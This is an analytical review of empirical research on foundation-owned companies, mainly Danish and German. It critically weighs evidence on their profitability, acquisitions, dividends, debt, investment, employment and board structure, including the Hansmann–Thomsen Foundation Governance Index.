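Schröder and Thomsen received money for their study from nine foundations and related bodies, including the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and William Demant foundations. Thomsen also acknowledges support from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. He wrote or co-wrote all the Danish studies described above, so much of the evidence depends on one researcher and his colleagues.

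The funders have an interest in the findings because American law has made foundation ownership rare, and other governments could restrict it too. Schröder and Thomsen recommend that policymakers treat foundation ownership the same as other forms of ownership. Thomsen goes further, saying governments should encourage it.

None of this shows that the results are wrong. Thomsen and his co-authors have published unwelcome findings, including the low returns of small foundation-owned companies and the decline with age. If funding has an influence, it more likely affects choices such as which measure of profit to put first. In the 2025 paper, measuring profit before depreciation makes the advantage several times larger.

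Dzansi's Swedish study and Herrmann and Franke's German one also found no clear disadvantage, and Draheim and Franke found only a small one. The funding is therefore unlikely to explain the finding that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others. Because of the funding, though, other researchers should repeat the study before anyone accepts that foundation-owned companies do better.

### Financial crises and acquisitions

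Schröder and Thomsen compared how Tobin's q changed after the 2008 financial crisis in foundation-owned companies and in similar companies under other owners. The foundation-owned companies gained 0.37 to 0.38 relative to the others in 2009 and 2010. This relative gain fell to 0.17 and was statistically less certain when they controlled for each company's permanent characteristics.

Investors may have valued an owner that would not sell in a panic. But ownership was not assigned at random, so another advantage that matters more in bad times, such as loyal customers, could also explain the result. German accounts do not show the same recovery. Draheim and Franke found that foundation-owned companies still had a lower ROA than others between 2008 and 2010, although most of the companies they studied were unlisted and so had no share price that could rise.

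Older evidence from banks is mixed. Thomsen describes a study by Øyvind Bøhren and Morten Josefsen in which ownerless Norwegian savings banks had an average ROA of 0.88 per cent between 1985 and 2002, compared with 0.32 per cent for commercial banks with shareholders. The savings banks did particularly well in the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992 because they had been more cautious. However, their depositors and other stakeholders elected the body that chose the board, and most industrial foundations face no such outside vote. Foundation-owned banks in Italy seem to have been less cautious. They had more bad loans and less capital than other banks, and local politicians dominated many of the foundations' boards.

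Acquisitions are a more direct test of Jensen's theory about spare cash. Schröder and Thomsen measured how buyers' share prices moved around the announcement of a deal. They included only completed purchases worth at least $10 million that gave the buyer control. They subtracted the daily return on the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, from the daily return on the buyer's shares, and added up the differences over three, seven and eleven days.

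Over seven days, the shares of foundation-owned buyers beat the index by 1.2 per cent on average, against 0.93 per cent for other buyers. Over eleven days, the figures were 1.4 and 0.7 per cent. After controls for country, the target's industry and features of the deal, the difference grew to between 4.5 and 4.9 percentage points, whichever period is used.

The gap depends heavily on the controls, growing from less than one point to almost five. The sample had only 196 deals, 54 of them by foundation-owned companies, so few close comparisons can have remained once the researchers divided them by country and industry. Using a single index is also a problem for an international sample. If a Danish company announces a purchase on a day when all Danish shares rise, the general rise can look like approval of the deal. Schröder and Thomsen chose a single index because they feared that national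 ones might absorb part of the effect they wanted to measure.

The size of the advantage is therefore doubtful. Foundation-owned buyers still did no worse than others on the simpler averages, which counts against the theory. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that foundations are choosy about acquisitions because paying in shares dilutes their control and paying in cash uses up their reserves.

### Stock market listing and charitable purpose

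Agency theory predicts that listed foundation-owned companies will earn more than unlisted ones, but Schröder and Thomsen found the opposite in a separate sample of 369 foundation-owned companies. The listed companies' ROA was 3.4 to 4.9 percentage points lower than that of unlisted companies of similar size in the same broad industries. The researchers suggest that minority shareholders push listed companies towards short-term profits. Alternatively, very profitable companies may need less outside money and so have less reason to list.

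Earlier studies differ on whether listed foundation-owned companies perform better than unlisted ones. According to Thomsen, his 2013 study with Hansmann compared Danish and Swedish foundation-owned companies with other listed Nordic companies from 2003 to 2009. Listed foundation-owned companies had a higher return on assets than their rivals, while unlisted ones had a lower return. In Germany, Draheim and Franke found that the disadvantage of foundation ownership disappeared in listed companies. *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Block, Jarchow and colleagues, 2020) reports no significant difference between listed and unlisted foundation-owned companies. The evidence is too inconsistent to show that a stock market listing either replaces an owner's supervision or hinders a patient board.

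Comparing charitable and family foundations should be a sharper test of whether a personal interest in profits matters. Block and colleagues found that companies owned by family foundations performed better than those owned by charitable ones, and that companies did better when members of the founding family sat on their management or supervisory boards. The researchers argue that relatives tend to be motivated and know the business, whereas some managers of charitable foundations lack business experience.

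Schröder and Thomsen reached a different result with international data. Companies under charitable foundations had an ROA about one percentage point higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their return on sales was significantly higher, by 5 to 6.4 percentage points. Return on sales can be high even when a company needs a lot of capital to make those sales, so ROA better measures how well a company uses its assets. Draheim and Franke, using German data, also found no significant difference in ROA between the two types of foundation once they controlled for other influences.

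A family's personal interest may help, but companies seem able to manage without it. Given Block and colleagues' result, the average for all foundation-owned companies may not apply to those under charities, where nobody with a financial interest monitors the company.

### Success before the foundation

Founders rarely set up a foundation to preserve a failing company. The good results could therefore be a selection effect, in which strong companies come under foundation ownership and stay strong for unrelated reasons.

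Schröder and Thomsen accept that founders choose carefully, but doubt that this explains the study's results. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and few founders can predict profits that far ahead. Research on profit persistence also suggests that unusually high returns typically move back towards the average within about five years. If foundation-owned companies had merely started out strong, their advantage should have faded, but those in the sample showed no sustained decline in profitability relative to other companies between 2001 and 2020.

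The researchers then divided the foundations by age. Companies that had been foundation-owned for more than 45 years had an ROA after depreciation about 0.6 points higher than the comparison group, while more recently transferred companies showed no difference. This is evidence against the selection argument, which implies that the advantage should be largest soon after the founder's gift. The Tobin's q results support the researchers' case less, since the advantage was about 0.5 in both age groups.

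But old foundations are also the ones that survived. Schröder and Thomsen identified foundation-owned companies from 2020 ownership data and traced them back to 2001. They checked annual reports for changes of owner, but a company that had collapsed or left the stock market before 2020 could easily be missing from the original list. The number of foundation-owned companies in their data rises from 31 in 2001 to 92 in 2019, as we would expect from a list drawn up near the end of the period.

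Old foundations could look better than young ones even if no board had improved, because badly run companies in the older group would have had more time to fail or shrink. Thomsen's 1999 finding that performance worsened with age is another reason not to rely on the pattern. In Germany, Draheim and Franke found that performance first improved with the foundation's age and then declined, but that only foundations more than a century old would do worse.

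Selection could also hide harm. If a company would have earned three points more than its rivals under its founder's heirs, but only matches those rivals under a foundation, it has lost three points, although a comparison would show no difference. The long period of foundation ownership is a good answer to this version of the objection, because once competition has eroded the founder's original advantage, less of it remains to hide the harm done by a bad board. The answer is weaker for companies with a famous brand or a long series of patents, whose advantages can last for generations.

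### Tests of cause and effect

Researchers need a fair comparison group to show that foundation-owned companies are no less profitable on average, but to show that foundation ownership made them profitable, they need to know what the same companies would have earned under different owners. Schröder and Thomsen do not read their results as evidence of a universal causal effect. They describe foundation ownership as competitive when a founder has chosen it, and the evidence for large companies supports that more modest claim.

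The most direct way to test the effect of foundation ownership is to follow companies as they change owners. Johan Kuhn and Thomsen did this in an unpublished 2015 study, comparing companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not. According to Thomsen, they found no significant effect on performance. This is evidence against the idea that companies deteriorate quickly without an owner, but it doesn't support the idea that they improve. Slow waste would be harder to detect, since ten years of steady bad investment lowered ROA by only about two points in the earlier worked example.

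Schröder and Thomsen also followed individual companies as the stake held by a charitable foundation rose or fell. An increase of ten percentage points in the stake was associated with an ROA about 1.0 to 1.3 points higher. Comparing each company with itself over time controls for permanent characteristics, such as a strong brand, but profits could still affect the stake. A struggling company may issue new shares to raise money, which reduces the foundation's percentage when ROA is already low. When the researchers allowed for a curved relationship, ROA fell until the stake reached somewhere between 20 and 25 per cent, then rose.

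Another of their tests tries to correct for selection by first predicting which companies have foundation owners, partly from how favorable each country's law is to such foundations. The correction works only if the law affects profits solely through ownership, which is doubtful because the countries differ in many other ways. The test produced an ROA advantage of 12 to 19 percentage points, more than the average company's ROA in the sample. This is too large to be believable, so the test adds little evidence against selection.

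Investors' reactions to changes in ownership are less favourable to foundation ownership. In a study published in 2020, Ann-Kristin Achleitner and colleagues examined 52 announcements that a foundation was raising or lowering its stake in a listed German company. Thomsen, who describes a 2017 version, reports that share prices rose on the 22 announcements of a reduction and did not fall significantly on the 30 announcements of an increase.

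Investors welcomed the foundations' departure, which they should not have done if they thought foundations were better owners than the alternatives. The rise in share prices could mean they expected tighter management under a new owner. It could also mean they saw a better chance of a takeover bid, which would bring them a high price for their shares even if the foundation had run the company well.

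## Dividends, retained profits and what the money is used for

A company can earn as much as its rivals and still be run for its insiders, if they keep the profit and use it to make their own positions larger and safer. Critics and supporters of foundation ownership both expect foundation-owned companies to pay out little of their profit. This is true of the German companies, most of which are unlisted, but seems not to be true of the listed companies in the largest international study.

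### Payouts in Germany and abroad

Draheim and Franke calculated how much each German company in their sample paid its owners, minus any new capital the owners put in. This net payout includes share buybacks as well as dividends, and it can also be calculated for partnerships, which declare no dividends. They divided it by the company's equity, the owners' capital recorded in its accounts. After adjusting for profits and debt, they found that foundation-owned companies paid out less each year than others, by 2.4 to 4.2 per cent of equity. The estimated difference shrinks as they exclude more of the extreme cases.

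The estimated difference is large. A company that earns 10 per cent on its equity and distributes 40 per cent of its profit pays out 4 per cent of equity a year, and the difference would remove more than half of that, or all of it at the upper end of the estimate. Some large groups owned by charitable foundations do pay out very little. Draheim and Franke report that Bosch distributed about 3 per cent of its net income, Mahle about 4 per cent and the engineering group Körber about 10 per cent. The average for companies in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, was about 40 per cent.

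Listed companies in other countries show the opposite pattern. Schröder and Thomsen's regression results show a payout ratio 8.7 percentage points higher in foundation-owned companies, although their discussion of dividends does not give the direction of the difference. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 16 points higher.

The two findings can both be true because only 21 of the 164 German companies were listed, whereas every company in the international comparison was. A listed company has outside shareholders who want an income and can sell if they do not get one. An unlisted company whose only large owner is a foundation does not face this pressure to pay dividends.

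The researchers also measured different things. Schröder and Thomsen counted dividends but not buybacks, which American companies use heavily. American companies account for 27 per cent of the observations in their comparison group but only 2 per cent of those on foundation-owned companies. They control for whether a country has a common-law system, as the United States does, which should remove some of the distortion. Still, higher dividends do not prove that foundation-owned companies return more money to shareholders overall. Low payouts seem to be well documented in Germany but not a general feature of foundation ownership.

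Draheim and Franke found that employee representation on the supervisory boards of the German companies had no effect on payouts or debt. Their finding gives no support to the suspicion that these companies keep so much of their profit because employees and managers block dividends to protect their jobs. German companies with more than 500 employees must give them a third of the seats on the supervisory board, and those with more than 2,000 must give them half. Draheim and Franke also found that companies under family foundations paid out no more than those under charities, even though the founder's relatives may receive some of the money.

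Limited access to new capital is a more likely reason for retaining profits, because a company that cannot easily sell shares has to save for investments such as a new factory. Draheim and Franke cite a 2012 survey in which 95 per cent of managers at foundation-owned companies called the difficulty of raising new equity a problem, although only 24 per cent called it a strong disadvantage.

### Lower debt and longer survival

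*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), the main Danish study of how these companies finance themselves, compared 394 foundation-owned companies with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. It did not measure dividends. Equity financed 52 per cent of assets in the foundation-owned companies and 42 per cent in the others. With controls for size, profitability and industry, the gap was 11 percentage points. It was 8 points among companies with at least 100 employees and 6 points when the comparison was with family companies.

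A high equity share means that the owners' capital and past profits, rather than loans, have paid for the company's buildings, stock and other assets. It does not necessarily mean that the company holds a lot of cash.

In an early draft of *Capital Structure in Industrial Foundations and Their Firms* (2013), Børsting, Kühn and colleagues also found that Danish foundation-owned companies had less debt. This surprised them because large companies usually borrow more, and the foundation-owned companies were on average more than five times as large as the others. In Germany, Draheim and Franke found that the median equity share was about a fifth higher in foundation-owned companies, but almost all of the difference came from companies owned by charitable foundations.

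As with payouts, the pattern nearly disappears among listed companies. In Schröder and Thomsen's sample, debt averaged 21.5 per cent of assets in foundation-owned companies and 22.8 per cent in the others.

Jensen would regard low debt as a loss of discipline, but it may simply reflect profitability. Børsting and colleagues describe the "pecking order" theory, in which investors offer less for new shares because they suspect that a company sells them when it knows they are overpriced. Companies therefore prefer to use their own profits first, then loans, and new shares only as a last resort. Profitable companies of every kind would then have little debt. But Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for profitability and still found a difference in debt between foundation-owned and other companies, so foundations or their charters probably add some caution.

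Companies that avoid debt in this way usually pay more tax, because interest is deductible from taxable profit. Their caution does not seem to get them much lower interest rates, since Draheim and Franke found that foundation-owned companies paid about the same rates as others.

In exchange, the company is more likely to survive. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that a foundation-owned company has a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for other companies. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because founders tend to set up a foundation only after decades of success, and companies that failed earlier never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The researchers therefore also compared companies that had already reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared, compared with 80 per cent of the others.

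This second comparison is still biased in the foundations' favour. Thomsen and colleagues count a company as gone if it closes or if another company absorbs it. A family that sells a healthy business for a good price can therefore be counted as a failure, while most foundations refuse to sell. In a separate test that controlled for other differences, foundation-owned companies were not statistically significantly less likely than family companies to disappear in a given year.

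### Patience that looks like hoarding

Thomsen and colleagues also scored each company's long-term behaviour, using an index that two other researchers had developed for family companies. The index combines nine measures. Three concern investment, such as whether the company reports research spending, and three concern employees, including wage growth and staff cuts. The other three are cash, other assets the company can quickly turn into cash, and the share of debt that is long-term.

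Foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 on average and the others 0.46. Most of this small advantage came from the financial measures. The two groups did not differ significantly on the employee measures. On investment, foundation-owned companies scored slightly higher than the others in the full sample but lower among companies with at least 100 employees. Their investment scores were about the same as those of family companies.

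Holding more cash raises a company's score on this index, but it can also be a warning sign of drift. The index therefore shows that Danish foundation-owned companies are financially cautious, but not whether their caution serves a long-term plan.

Executive departures are a better test. Foundation-owned companies lost an average of 0.13 executives a year, compared with 0.07 at other companies. After adjusting for the larger management teams at foundation-owned companies, however, Thomsen and colleagues found that executives there were less likely to leave.

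Foundation-owned companies usually had 0.07 fewer executive departures per company than those with other owners, but after a loss their departures rose by 0.09 more, which eliminated the difference. Compared with family companies, they usually had only 0.03 fewer departures, and after a loss the rise was 0.10 greater, so more executives left loss-making foundation-owned companies than loss-making family ones. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that families find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives.

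Defenders of foundation ownership predict this behaviour, and it is one of the few findings that patience and complacency do not explain equally well. However, the data do not show whether executives resigned or the board dismissed them. Among companies with at least 100 employees, which matter most for judging groups such as Novo Nordisk, the stronger reaction to losses could also be due to chance.

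### Investment, research and cash

If retained profits pay for useful projects, foundation-owned companies should invest more than others. The listed foundation-owned companies in Schröder and Thomsen's sample did, spending about one percentage point more of their assets on buildings and equipment each year than other companies. The average for the whole sample was 7.6 per cent. This extra investment also helps to explain why their advantage in ROA is so much smaller after depreciation than before it, since a company that buys more equipment has more to write off.

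The evidence on research is thinner. When Schröder and Thomsen added research spending to the total, the difference rose to between 1.3 and 1.5 points. At most half a point of that comes from research, and the two estimates being compared come from slightly different sets of companies. The result for the combined total is also less certain when all controls are included. This evidence is too weak to credit foundation ownership with a large increase in research, even though such an increase would fit the idea of a patient owner waiting for a new medicine.

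Companies can invest heavily but badly, as Jensen's oil companies did. But companies with many idle factories should have lower sales per unit of assets, and these companies had higher sales. Unlisted foundation-owned companies invested the most. Their fixed assets grew faster than those of listed ones, by about 3 per cent of total assets a year, and they were also more profitable. Some of the money that unlisted companies retain therefore seems to go into productive equipment.

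Danish foundation-owned companies fit this account less well, since they grew more slowly than other companies and the larger ones scored lower on investment. If they retained more profit and still grew more slowly, much of the money must have replaced loans, which makes a company safer but does not produce new medicines or machines.

A self-serving board would be most likely to keep money it had no use for as cash. The foundation-owned companies that Schröder and Thomsen studied held slightly less cash than the other companies, before any adjustment for size or industry. This is evidence against hoarding, at least among companies whose shares are traded.

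One result does point the other way. The advantage in ROA before depreciation was largest for foundation-owned companies with little cash and shrank as cash increased. Schröder and Thomsen say that it tapers off once cash exceeds roughly 14 per cent of assets. Their coefficients imply an advantage of 5.3 points for a company with no cash, falling by 0.23 points for each extra percentage point of cash, so that it would vanish at about 23 per cent:

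5.3 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 23

Cash lowers ROA in any company, but this additional decline occurs only in foundation-owned companies. We would expect it if boards without owners supervised cash-rich companies less well than those with little cash. But the result is statistically weak, and the cause could run in the other direction, since a cautious board that expects bad years may build up cash before profits fall.

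### Jobs, pay and social scores

Employees are insiders too, and a board with no owner to satisfy might give them more of the company's income. Draheim and Franke tested this and found that the median share of revenue spent on staff was about 31 per cent higher in German foundation-owned companies than in the comparison group. Spending on materials was about 21 per cent lower. Companies with employee representatives on the supervisory board also relied more on labour, which led the researchers to conclude that foundations give employees more influence.

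If so, the employees used that influence with restraint. Average pay per employee was the same under both kinds of owner, and jobs were no safer in the foundation-owned companies. When revenue fell by 10 per cent, staff costs fell by 2.7 per cent in the comparison group and by 2.8 per cent in most foundation-owned companies. In the few where the foundation was a partner with unlimited liability, staff costs fell by 5.7 per cent.

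The larger workforces may reflect in-house production rather than influence. A company that makes its own parts employs more people and buys fewer materials than one that orders them from suppliers, and some founders may have built their companies this way long before they thought of a foundation. There is also little sign of overstaffing. In Draheim and Franke's regressions, companies that spent more on staff relative to materials had a higher return on assets, and the researchers wonder whether the other companies outsource too much.

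The pessimistic theory predicts that top executives will enrich themselves, since they have the most opportunity to do so. Draheim and Franke compared executive pay at 55 foundation-owned companies and 192 others. Pay per executive did not differ between the two groups. Total pay for the management board was slightly higher under foundations, but the evidence for this was weak. Small companies do not have to publish these figures, and the figures leave out perks such as a grand office. Even so, the similar pay per executive is direct evidence against one of the theory's clearest predictions.

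The accounts contain a similar hint. Executives who want to look successful can shift profits from one year to another, and researchers look for this by comparing reported profits with those they would expect from a company's sales and equipment. Schröder and Thomsen found that the unexplained differences were smaller in foundation-owned companies than in other companies, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of assets, so the finding counts only slightly in the boards' favour.

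Supporters often say that foundations protect jobs in hard times. Thomsen and colleagues expected to find this and cited a 2017 study by Børsting and Thomsen in support, but their own employee measures showed no advantage. Schröder and Thomsen report that listed foundation-owned companies kept more of their staff during the financial crisis. Their estimate is too large to take literally. It implies that headcount almost doubled relative to similar companies within about two years:

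e^0.68 ≈ 1.97

The layoff test has only 197 yearly observations and does not control for each company's permanent characteristics, so a change in which companies reported their staff numbers could have produced much of the effect. The result is also significant only at the 10 per cent level. The German results are a better guide because they come from several thousand observations, and they show no special protection for staff.

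On pay, the international results conflict with the German ones. Schröder and Thomsen found lower labour costs per employee in foundation-owned companies, but this is more likely to reflect where the companies are than boards keeping wages down. India supplies 16 per cent of the observations on foundation-owned companies and less than 2 per cent of those on the comparison group. The regression controls for economic growth but not for a country's general wage level, so it cannot separate the effect of ownership from the effect of being in a low-wage country. Draheim and Franke, who found equal pay, avoid this problem because all their companies are German.

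Retained profits could also pay for cleaner production or better working conditions. Schröder and Thomsen cite another of their 2025 papers, which found higher environmental and social scores in foundation-owned companies. That paper set the threshold for foundation ownership at 10 per cent, half the level in their study of profits, so foundations may not have controlled all the companies in it. In the study of profits, foundation-owned companies also scored higher on a measure of staff development and were more likely to publish a statement of purpose beyond making money.

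Higher scores are more persuasive than a statement of purpose, which is easy to write, but they do not show whether a company is drifting from its founder's wishes. A board that cuts pollution may be following those wishes or its own, and we can only determine which by reading the charter.

### How long patience takes to pay

Much of the evidence fits both patience and hoarding, so it helps to calculate how long the two could look alike. Suppose two companies each start with equity of 100 and earn 10 per cent on it. The generous one pays out half its profit every year and the thrifty one a fifth, so their first dividends are 5 and 2.

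The generous company keeps 5 of its profit of 10, so its equity, profit and dividend all grow by 5 per cent a year. The thrifty company keeps 8, so they grow by 8 per cent. After n years, the two dividends are equal when:

5 × 1.05ⁿ = 2 × 1.08ⁿ

n = ln(2.5) ÷ ln(1.08 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 32.5

The thrifty company therefore pays the larger yearly dividend only after about 33 years. Its cumulative dividends catch up in the 47th year.

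Suppose the thrifty company's original business still earns 10 a year, but the profits it retains earn only 4 per cent. Its profit then grows by 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 per cent a year. As long as the generous company keeps growing by 5 per cent, the thrifty company's dividend never catches up. If the generous company also earned only 4 per cent on new investment, the thrifty company's dividend would overtake it after about 78 years.

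| Years from the start | Generous company's dividend | Thrifty company's dividend, retained profits earn 10% | Thrifty company's dividend, retained profits earn 4% | Return on equity in the 4% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 7.1% |
| 20 | 13.3 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 5.9% |
| 30 | 21.6 | 20.1 | 5.1 | 5.2% |
| 40 | 35.2 | 43.4 | 7.1 | 4.8% |

Both versions of the thrifty company pay lower dividends than the generous one for three decades. During that time, both boards can say that retaining profits will lead to higher dividends later, and few of their current directors will still be serving when anyone can check.

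Return on equity distinguishes the two cases sooner. It stays at 10 per cent in the patient company but falls to about 7 per cent within ten years in the hoarding one. A difference of that size can have other causes, though. In Draheim and Franke's sample, the median return on equity was about a quarter lower in foundation-owned companies than in others, which is close to the fall in the example after ten years of poor investment. But their median return on assets was only about a tenth lower, so much of the gap in return on equity probably comes from lower debt. A company that borrows less relies more on equity, so the same profit is a smaller percentage of that equity.

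So outsiders need to know what the retained money earns, and whether the foundation could earn more with it elsewhere. If the company earns as much as the foundation could, retaining profits need not reduce the total available for grants in the long run. But it does change who receives them, because a larger grant in 33 years does not help a patient or researcher who needs the money now.

### Money that stops at the foundation

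A foundation can keep the dividends it receives from the company instead of giving them away, although Danish law puts some pressure on foundation boards to spend their income.

Børsting and colleagues describe a common way to ease this pressure, in which the foundation places a holding company between itself and the business and leaves dividends there until it needs them. This can save tax, and it lets the board plan its donations instead of having to pass money on soon after it arrives. A high payout ratio at the operating company is therefore a poor guide to how much reaches a charity, because the money may still be in the holding company.

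Foundations that own subsidiaries have little debt of their own. In Børsting and colleagues' draft, their debt averaged 13 per cent of assets where the foundation owned the business directly and 25 per cent where it used a holding company. Foundations that ran a business themselves averaged 49 per cent. The researchers see low debt as a reserve that makes the foundation a more stable owner. A foundation with money to spare can rescue its company or buy new shares without losing control.

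They also tried to measure how far foundations rely on dividends from their companies, but had usable data for only 30 observations. In the median case, dividends were 1 per cent of the foundation's debt, while its total financial income was more than twice its debt. That might mean many foundations live mainly on other investments, or that their companies paid almost nothing in the years covered. Thirty observations are too few to tell, and the paper was still a draft.

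A foundation's growing wealth is weak evidence of drift, because some accumulation is compulsory. Foundations have a duty to preserve their capital, and Draheim and Franke note that in Germany this means preserving its value after inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent in a year, a foundation with €1 billion must add €20 million to maintain that value. Its assets also grow whenever the company's shares rise, even if the board gives away all the money it receives.

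Large grants are weak evidence that a foundation isn't keeping more money than it needs, because it can give away billions and still keep most of its income. A fair test would add up the income of the foundation and its holding company over many years, subtract what they needed to preserve their capital and keep control of the business, and compare the remainder with the grants made over the same period.

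The split between dividends and retained profits also depends on who decides it. At Novo, one board controls both the votes and the grants, so its members can weigh a new laboratory against a larger reserve. At Bosch, the partners in the trust company lose nothing personally when Bosch keeps its profits, and the people at the Stiftung who would have to cancel a project cannot outvote them.

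## Why some foundations govern better than others

Foundations also differ in how close their boards are to the company's managers. In some Danish foundations, the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's, and they meet in the company's offices, so the foundation is little more than a legal entity. Others have their own board, staff and building, and hold stakes in several businesses. An average return for all foundation-owned companies may therefore hide differences between well-run and poorly run foundations.

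Hansmann and Thomsen studied a sample of 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 to find out why some foundations govern better than others. They began with an official list of about 1,100 industrial foundations and kept those that held more than half the votes in a sizeable company, for example one with at least 50 employees, leaving out banks. Because foundations own all the companies in the sample, the comparison cannot show whether foundations are better owners than investors. But it doesn't require matching foundation-owned companies with very different rivals, a problem that weakens much of the research on average profitability.

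### How the index works

The Foundation Governance Index scores foundations from 0 to 5, with one point for each feature that should lead their directors to see the company as an outside owner would.

A foundation gets a point for board separation if no more than two of its directors also sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards have to judge their own decisions, whereas a separate board can choose and replace the company's directors as an owner would. One or two shared members may still be useful because they know what is going on in the company.

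Two of the six components concern other shareholders, and a foundation can earn a point for only one of them, so the maximum score is five. It gets the point if the company has private minority owners, who may complain about poor results and may make the directors feel responsible for someone else's money, or if the minority shares trade on a stock exchange, where a falling price shows investors' judgement publicly and directors cannot easily ignore it.

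A foundation gets a point for owning a second company, because its board can compare the two and could credibly sell one. It gets another for having a separate address from the company, on the theory that directors judge managers more objectively when they do not share a building with them. The last point goes to foundations whose charters set out a general charitable purpose, because their directors need profits to give money away and so have something like a profit motive. Foundations whose charters confine giving to one field, such as biomedical research, do not get this point, though Hansmann and Thomsen concede that such foundations may care more about their cause.

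In the table, an observation is one company in one year.

| Component | Share of observations with the point | Average ROA without it | Average ROA with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | 41% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Private minority owners | 29% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Listed minority shares | 13% | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| More than one company | 27% | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Separate address | 24% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
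| General charitable purpose | 73% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The Milton Hershey School Trust, for example, controls the American chocolate maker Hershey. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, report that in 2002 it held about 32 per cent of the company's shares and 77 per cent of the votes. The other shares trade in New York, so the trust gets the point for a listed minority but not the one for private owners. It gets another for owning a second business, a local entertainment and resorts company, but none for charitable purpose, because its money goes to a single school for needy children. Its total is two points, or four if it has its own address and shares no more than two directors with the company. A score of four would put it well above most Danish foundations.

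### Scores and profits

Average ROA rises steeply with the score, except at the very bottom.

| Score | Average ROA | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 37% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 5% |

More than two-thirds of the observations have a score of 2 or less, and their average return on assets is about 3.6 per cent. The high returns are among observations with scores of 4 and 5, which come from only about 14 companies, given roughly five yearly observations per company.

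Large companies tend to have both higher scores and higher returns, so the raw averages exaggerate what the structure contributes. After controlling for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point on the score was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, plus or minus about 0.8. Over the whole scale, that adds up to 5.5 percentage points, compared with 9.3 in the table. The effect is still large for companies that earned 5 per cent on average.

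Higher scores also went with faster growth in sales, so scarce capital is unlikely to explain the higher returns.

It is much harder to say which features help. When Hansmann and Thomsen entered all six in one regression, only private minority owners stood out, and only weakly. In the same regression, the gap between listed and unlisted companies shrank from more than six points to 0.2. In Schröder and Thomsen's later international sample, listed foundation-owned companies earned less than unlisted ones, so the point for a stock market listing looks especially doubtful.

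Hansmann and Thomsen believe that the six features work together and that their total measures something real. When they removed each feature in turn, the other five still predicted return on assets, although the evidence was weak in two of the six cases. A single feature is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. The test doesn't justify giving all six the same weight, and Hansmann and Thomsen call simply adding them up somewhat arbitrary.

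Separating the foundation's board from the company also seems to help only up to a point. ROA averaged 9.4 per cent where the foundation's board included one or more company directors or executives but they made up no more than a quarter of it, which usually means one or two people. It averaged 4.0 per cent where they made up the whole board and 3.5 per cent where there were none. A completely separate board may know too little about the company to supervise it. Only 7 per cent of the observations involve completely separate boards, so a few unlucky companies could explain the low figure, but the index gives these boards a full point for their separation even though their companies had below-average results.

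The index also gives every shared board member equal weight, even a chairman who leads both boards, as at Novo Nordisk.

Another result fits poorly with the idea that distance from the company is what matters. About a third of the foundations had their own chief executive, which ought to make them more independent of the company. Their companies' ROA was 2.8 points lower than that of companies with similar scores. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a full-time executive may come to identify with the company and persuade the board to take the same view. That is possible, but they could have explained a higher ROA just as easily.

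### Does the structure cause the profits?

A profitable company can more easily list its shares, buy other businesses and pay for separate offices, so a high score could be a result of success. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that this is not the main explanation because most boards took their shape by accident. The founder's family and friends influenced who sat on them, and later directors kept the arrangement. The people Hansmann and Thomsen interviewed had given little thought to whether the arrangement affected profits.

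When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the effect fell almost to zero. But companies' scores hardly change, so the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about two percentage points of ROA below zero to two above. This test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

To test whether structure affects profit or the reverse, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated index scores for 1998, five years before the main period, for the 84 companies with enough information. Each additional point on the index in 1998 predicted an ROA about 1.3 points higher between 2003 and 2008. Companies that were more profitable in 1998 had slightly lower scores later. Hansmann and Thomsen conclude that the link is at least partly due to structure affecting profit.

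The 1998 figures support this less well than they first appear to. If a lasting structure raised profits every year, companies that did well in 1998 should usually have done well later too, but ROA in 1998 did not predict later ROA. This is probably because a single year's profit is a poor guide to how good a company is, as Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge. If so, the fact that 1998 ROA did not predict later scores tells us little about whether success leads to high scores. And if scores were as stable before 2003 as they were afterwards, the negative relationship between 1998 ROA and later scores suggests that high-scoring companies may not have been more profitable in 1998.

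The test also does not rule out an earlier cause of both the high scores and the high profits. A company that had a great success in the 1970s might have listed its shares, moved its foundation into separate offices and developed other good products. It would have a high score in 1998 and high profits ten years later, even if the foundation's board had contributed nothing.

Changes of chief executive show more directly what boards do. About 6.5 per cent of the companies changed chief executive each year, which fits the generally low turnover under foundation ownership. Each extra point on the index multiplied the odds of a change by 1.6, which would raise a 6.5 per cent chance to about 10 per cent.

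The difference was greater after a bad year. In the estimate that allows for this, an extra point multiplied the odds of a change of chief executive by about 2.1 if the company had made no profit the year before, and by 1.4 if its ROA had been 10 per cent. We would expect this if distant boards find it easier to dismiss a failing chief executive. However, the data do not separate dismissals from retirements, and at the average rate the 343 observations would include only about 22 changes of chief executive. The stronger effect after poor results is also significant only at the 10 per cent level.

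Research on ordinary companies has mostly failed to find that independent directors improve results, which is another reason for caution. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that ordinary companies may already have chosen the boards that suited them, which would hide any effect, whereas foundations acquired theirs more or less at random. They add that foundation directors are more independent than any others because no shareholder can remove them, but in standard theory that immunity is the problem.

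I consider the index a promising lead at most. The pattern is strong, but it comes from one country, one short period and a small number of very successful companies.

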